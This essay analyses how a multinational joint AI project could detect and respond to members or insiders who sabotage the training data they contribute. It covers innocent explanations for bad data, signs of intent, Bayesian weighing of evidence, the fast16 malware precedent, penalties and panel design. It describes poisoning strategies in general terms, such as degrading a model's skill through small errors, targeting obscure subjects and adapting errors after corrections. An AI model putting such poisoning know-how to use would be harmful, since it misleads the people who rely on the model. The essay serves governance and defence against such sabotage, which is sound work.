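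A few exercises can't establish that the rate of false accusations is low. If the investigators accuse nobody in ten clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, since a team with that rate would get through ten clean runs without a mistake about one time in twenty.

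## Telling sabotage from carelessness and deciding what to do

Suppose the counterfactual runs show that replacing one member's incident archive with trusted data restores the four points the joint model lost in cyber defence, at every model size the investigators try. They now know which data lowered the score, but not why the data was bad. Training uses only the files, so the results would have been the same whether a spy or an overworked clerk had prepared them.

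Investigators would have to prove intent to degrade the model before calling the contribution covert sabotage, and much bad conduct lacks that intent. A member may knowingly deliver a poor archive to meet a quota, for example. The Oxford proposal could make this tempting, because Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members could contribute agreed amounts of money, computing power, data or staff and receive licensing rights and access in proportion. If a project measures data by volume, a member can gain more by padding its contribution with poor material. Padding is probably much more common than sabotage, though nobody has counted cases of either.

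Someone inside a member organisation may also sabotage its data without its approval. Banerjee and Aarne describe insiders who act for a foreign intelligence service, for an ideology or out of a personal grievance. One employee of a national library could spoil its contribution without the library or its government knowing. An intruder could do the same, and then the accused member would be one of the victims.

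### Innocent explanations

Poor curation is the most ordinary explanation. Staff collect what is easy to get, and one bad scan setting or labelling rule can ruin a whole collection, as happened with the mislabelled vulnerability data. The damage often stays within one subject because a single team handled it.

Careless translation can produce errors that look planned. In German, 1.500 means fifteen hundred and *Billion* means a million million. If a program translating into English leaves the full stop and the word unchanged, both figures become a thousand times too small. The errors would cluster in subjects with many large numbers, would all make figures too small, and would pass a spelling check.

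Old documents contain what experts believed at the time. Medical textbooks from before the 1980s blame stomach ulcers on stress and acid, whereas doctors now attribute most of them to a bacterium or to painkillers. In 2017 the American standards agency NIST advised against forcing people to change their passwords regularly, so older security manuals contributed in good faith will contain the opposite advice. Investigators can test whether outdated sources explain the errors by checking whether the errors match the textbooks of a particular period.

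Deletions made under secrecy rules are harder to judge because someone removed the useful part on purpose. Before a national computer emergency team releases an incident report, it may delete the names of the affected systems and any account of how its analysts noticed the intruders. The remaining text records that an intrusion happened and that the team dealt with it, which teaches a model very little about detection. Investigators might even find a written order to strip the detail, which would show a wish to protect a secret. They would need to ask whether the member told its partners about the deletions and whether it sends everyone else the same stripped version.

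### Evidence that would count against them

Investigators can't infer much from errors confined to one subject until they know who prepared the data on the others. If the same staff used the same software to prepare a member's physics and chemistry journals, and only the chemistry journals contain wrong constants, carelessness becomes a less likely explanation. If a separate institute prepared the chemistry journals, carelessness there would produce roughly this pattern.

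Errors that all favour one outcome are more suspicious, because independent mistakes usually go in different directions. Suppose an archive of threat assessments contains 20 errors about the skill of foreign hacking groups, and 18 of them underrate the same country's groups. If each error were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance in about one in 2,500 archives. But this calculation assumes 20 separate mistakes, so investigators first have to check whether any of the errors share a cause. If all 18 come from one outdated table that an analyst copied from report to report, they count as a single mistake, which had to go in one direction or the other.

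A member may also keep cleaner data for its own model. This alone does not prove sabotage, because a project can allow it, as Tapestry's planners intend to. It is more suspicious if the member trained its own model on a corrected version of an archive, but delivered the uncorrected version and described it as the best available. The dates would still matter, because a member that corrected the archive only after delivery may simply have failed to send the new version.

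Finding the same errors in the data for the member's own model would suggest carelessness. A saboteur might accept damage to their own model as cover, but most would want to avoid it.

Altered records are probably the strongest evidence of the four. A backdated log entry, or a file that doesn't match its signed hash, shows that somebody wanted to hide something. That may have been an embarrassing mistake, since staff who discover that they have ruined an archive may rewrite the log to save their jobs. This explanation is less plausible for an alteration made before the delivery than for one made the week after the joint model's scores came out.

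A member's refusal to let inspectors in is weaker evidence of sabotage than it may seem. A member that handles classified reports may have no legal power to open its offices, and a competent saboteur would have prepared tidy files to show the inspectors.

### What a member would gain and lose

A member that weakens the joint model also harms itself, unless it can repair its own version, and it risks expulsion from the project. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost about $2.8 billion in 2027, excluding staff, but warn that the method behind such figures is unreliable. If a member had a one-in-five chance of being exposed, and exposure led to expulsion and forced it to train an equivalent model alone, its expected cost would be $560 million, excluding any diplomatic damage.

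Withholding good data carries almost none of this risk, and for many purposes it works about as well. A member with a high domain share can leave a large gap by withholding its archive. If its share is low, sending worthless files can't do much harm anyway. Sabotage would therefore be the better choice in fairly few situations. The member might have promised to deliver its archive and be unable to refuse without explaining why. Or it might hold data on an obscure subject, where few other documents would contradict a false statement.

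A saboteur might also want its partners to rely on the weak skill. Partners who wrongly believe that the model can analyse a certain kind of intrusion may stop looking for it by other means, which they would use if they knew about the weakness.

A member could gain from degrading the joint model. If it had a better national model, it could sell that to customers dissatisfied with the joint one. Under the Oxford proposal, members' own companies would also build products on the shared foundation and might compete with each other. Abecassis and colleagues also expect the partnership to strengthen its members' military capabilities. One member could come to fear what another would do with a model that is good at cyber operations, especially if relations worsened after both had joined. It could ask the project to hold the skill back openly, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7, but the other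 members might refuse.

Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to spend much on sabotaging AI models at present, because the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI and AI is not yet essential to developing weapons. They think both could change, and note that states have already sabotaged nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. Their argument concerns attacks on American companies by rivals. Partners in a joint model have more to lose from such an attack, but they also have much easier access.

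### The fast16 precedent

In April 2026, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, reported a precedent for sabotage through small errors. *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* describes malware called fast16, whose core components date from 2005. (Stuxnet is the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.) Fast16 made specialised engineering and physics software return slightly wrong results. It also spread to other computers on the same network, so a colleague who repeated a calculation on one of them might well have got the same wrong answer. As SentinelLABS points out, repeating the calculation on a separate system would have defeated the sabotage.

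A lack of known cases is weak evidence that this kind of sabotage doesn't happen. Nobody publicly described fast16 for about twenty years. Somebody had uploaded its main program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, nearly a decade before the first public report on it, but only one product flagged the program when that report came out.

Symantec's *Fast16*, a follow-up by another security company, confirms two of the targeted programs. Symantec found that the malware interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and concludes that its makers almost certainly meant to disrupt nuclear weapons research. The company doesn't know whether they succeeded. An expert might have noticed inconsistencies in the results. The makers also seem to have added support for an older version of one program after they had already supported a newer one, and Symantec suggests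 that users may have gone back to the older version because the newer one was giving strange answers.

Nobody has established who made fast16. SentinelLABS calls it state-level work but doesn't name a state. The main clue is a list of software names that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked from the US National Security Agency in 2017. The agency's operators used the list to identify programs on a target's computer that belonged to friends or to rival states, and the entry for fast16 instructed them to ignore it and carry on. The agency therefore knew of the malware, but either it or an ally could have written it. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it "probably US in origin", and SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* says only that the United States may have developed it. The victim is uncertain too. Schneier on Security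 states as fact that fast16 was used against Iran, but the analysis in Homeland Security Newswire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, carried out with Symantec, claims only that Iran was a credible target.

Fast16 is good evidence that somebody with a state's resources thought small errors were worth causing, but it is much weaker evidence about partners in a joint model. Its makers attacked from outside, and nothing suggests that they needed the victims' results for their own work. They also changed the numbers directly as the software ran, whereas a bad document is only one of many on its subject that the model learns from. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) argues that such an operation is almost impossible without knowing nearly every detail of the target. A partner knows its own archive well, but it may not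 know what the others will deliver or how the model will generalise from the combined data.

The two cases differ most in their evidence of intent. Fast16 interferes with one kind of simulation and leaves the rest alone, which can't have come about by accident, so analysts could tell its purpose from its code, although they couldn't prove who wrote it. In a joint project with signed deliveries, the partners know who supplied each file but not why the errors are there.

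Symantec found that fast16 had separate rules for up to ten versions of the software it targeted, which suggests that its makers followed their victims' updates for years. Similar adaptation by a project member would be a warning sign. A careless member may well repeat a mistake but is unlikely to adapt to the correction. If a member's data contained a new error each time the project corrected the last one, and each error weakened the same skill, that would be far better evidence of intent than a single bad delivery.

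### Combining the findings with Bayes' rule

Investigators can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a finding should raise a suspicion. As an invented example, suppose 2 per cent of the faults that projects trace to a member are sabotage and the rest are carelessness. Suppose investigators then find that the errors in one case all favour one outcome, which happens in 60 per cent of sabotage cases and 5 per cent of careless ones.

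Out of 1,000 traced faults, 20 would be sabotage and 980 carelessness. The finding would appear in 12 of the 20 and 49 of the 980. Of the 61 cases with the finding, 12 are sabotage, so the probability is

12 / (12 + 49) = 0.197,

or about 20 per cent. The finding is twelve times likelier under sabotage, yet four in five of the members that show it are still innocent, because careless members are so much more numerous.

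Now suppose the investigators also find an altered record, and that such records appear in 50 per cent of sabotage cases and 5 per cent of careless ones. That would be 6 of the 12 sabotage cases and about 2.45 of the 49 careless ones. The probability of sabotage rises to 6/(6 + 2.45), or about 71 per cent.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure, which nobody knows.

| Share of traced faults that are sabotage | After one finding | After both findings |
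|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6% | 38% |
| 2% | 20% | 71% |
| 10% | 57% | 93% |

Two members of an investigating panel could agree on every piece of evidence and still reach different verdicts because one of them trusted the accused state less to begin with. Each member should therefore disclose the probability of sabotage they assumed before seeing the evidence.

The second step also assumes that the findings are independent among careless members. Often they aren't, because a badly run archive is likely to have both one-sided errors and a muddled log. If, after allowing for this, the investigators judged the altered record only twice as likely under sabotage as under carelessness, the probability of sabotage would rise from 20 per cent to 33 per cent, not to 71 per cent.

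The same calculation should include evidence in the member's favour. Suppose the investigators learn that the member trained its own national model on the same faulty files. If that is eight times more likely under carelessness than under sabotage, the probability of sabotage would fall from 71 per cent to about 23 per cent.

If investigators check for many suspicious signs, at least one will probably turn up by chance, as happens when they run many subject tests. They should therefore write down which signs they will look for before they open the files.

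A project can measure part of this by auditing archives that nobody suspects and counting how many have one-sided errors or gaps in their logs, which gives a rough rate for honest members. It cannot estimate the rate for saboteurs this way, because there are no known cases to count. If there is still a one-in-five chance that the investigators traced the fault to the wrong member, the 71 per cent drops to about 57 per cent.

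### Matching the response to the proof

Most of what a project can do about bad data doesn't require a finding of intent.

| Response | What the project needs to show first |
|---|---|
| Inspect the data | An unexplained drop, or a poor result in a trial run |
| Lower its weight | Other data on the subject teaches the model more |
| Replace it | A run with better data in its place scores higher |
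| Retrain the model | The skill comes back in smaller runs, and the loss is worth the cost |
| Suspend the member | Strong evidence of intent, or repeated refusal to correct known faults |

Inspection comes first because it takes little effort and may settle the matter. The project should freeze copies of the data and logs before anyone edits a file, and the member should do the same with its own.

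Lowering an archive's weight in training suits data that is merely thin or repetitive, but it is a poor remedy for false statements. If no other document contradicts a wrong figure, halving the archive's weight may leave the model with the same wrong answer, because it still has no other figure to learn.

Replacing the archive is better when another source exists. When only one country runs the reactor in question, the project needs that country's engineers to correct the archive, and they are less likely to help after an accusation.

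Based on the projection by Abecassis and colleagues, retraining a leading model from the beginning in 2027 would cost another 2.8 billion dollars, and repeating only a final stage that used a tenth of the computing power would cost about 280 million. Undoing a single update is cheaper but works cleanly only for the latest merge. If the degradation is small, the members may prefer to warn users that the model is weak in the affected subject and fix the data for the next model.

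Suspension is the only one of these measures that punishes, and it needs the most proof. A simple rule is to suspend only if the probability of sabotage exceeds

F / (F + H),

where F is the harm from suspending an innocent member and H is the harm from keeping a guilty one. If a false suspension would do four times as much harm, the threshold is 80 per cent, and a member at 71 per cent stays in while the project replaces its data and checks its next delivery more closely. For an inspection, a mistake might do only a twentieth as much harm as leaving real sabotage alone. The threshold is then about 5 per cent, and a single suspicious finding is enough.

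Suspension may be a light penalty even for a member that is guilty of sabotage. In Tapestry's design, each member owns its national version of the model, so a suspended member would keep that version and lose only later improvements. A partnership that licenses its model could withdraw access altogether, a heavier penalty that would also do more harm to a member suspended by mistake.

### The cost of a false accusation

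If a project suspended members at a 71 per cent probability of guilt, 29 of every 100 it suspended would be innocent. An innocent member that leaves takes its data, computing power and experts with it. If it was the main source on some subject, expelling it could damage the model's skill in that subject more than the faulty archive did. The accused government may also treat the charge as a hostile act and retaliate in another field.

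After the case, the safest course for each remaining member would be to contribute only well-known, heavily checked material and withhold its rare and untidy archives, although those archives are the main reason for having partners. Staff who noticed a mistake in an earlier delivery would have good reason not to report it. A project can reduce this problem by promising not to punish members for faults they promptly report. In American aviation, pilots who quickly report an unintentional breach of the rules to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty.

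### Who should judge

The engineers who run the training should decide whether data is good enough to use, but not whether a state meant harm. They may have approved the archive themselves, and blaming the supplier would clear them.

Abecassis and colleagues recommend that member states oversee an appointed leadership but leave it free to act, partly to avoid the slow consensus-building that has held back other international projects. For bad data, this could mean letting the leadership inspect, reweight or replace a contribution within days on its own authority. Suspending a member would require a report from an independent panel, followed by a vote of the other members.

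The panel needs specialists in the subject, people who understand model training, and someone used to weighing evidence. None of them should come from the accused member or from any member that would gain from its removal. The second condition is hard to meet if licensing rights depend on contributions, because removing one member's data raises every other member's share. The project could freeze the shares until the case is over, or hire the panel from outside the membership.

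The panel can also ask outside experts to judge the data without knowing who contributed it. Its staff would mix samples from the suspect archive with similar ones from other members, remove the names and ask the experts which samples contain errors and what probably caused them. If the experts find the same kinds of error at the same rate in every member's archive, the case for sabotage is weak. This works less well for documents in a language that only one member uses, since the experts would recognise whose they are.

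The accused member should see the evidence and have a chance to explain it, and a second team should repeat the decisive runs. As well as guilty or innocent, the panel should be able to return a third verdict, that the data was faulty and it couldn't determine why. This will probably be the honest answer in most cases.

### Abuse of the right to remove data

A project that can remove any member's data can also use that power to push a member out. A majority could declare a partner's archive substandard in order to cut the partner's share of the rights, leave its language badly served or get rid of accurate documents about a disputed border. Evidence would be easy to produce because, with enough subject tests to choose from, someone can nearly always find one on which a given archive seems to do harm. The choice of replacement data can also make a useful archive look harmful.

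Tapestry's planners have considered a related danger under the name of anti-capture. The AI Alliance reports that Christopher Nguyễn of the company Aitomatic said at the Paris workshop, "You can't participate and then have things yanked from you". He wanted the architecture to guarantee this, so that members wouldn't have to rely on policy alone. The architecture does let a member keep its own version of the model. But it is also meant to let maintainers roll back individual contributions, and no architecture can determine whether they have a good reason to do so.

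Rules can make the abuse harder. Before anyone delivers data, the project can set the tests, the comparison data and how large a drop in performance counts, then apply these to every member's contribution, including those of members who complain. It can audit a few archives at random each year, so that being inspected doesn't mark a member as a suspect. If it removes a member's data, it can keep a copy and restore the data after one training round unless a new test supports the removal. The member would keep its vote and access in the meantime, unless the panel found strong evidence of intent. These rules would also protect a real saboteur for a round or two, but the project could still leave the bad data out of the model during that time.
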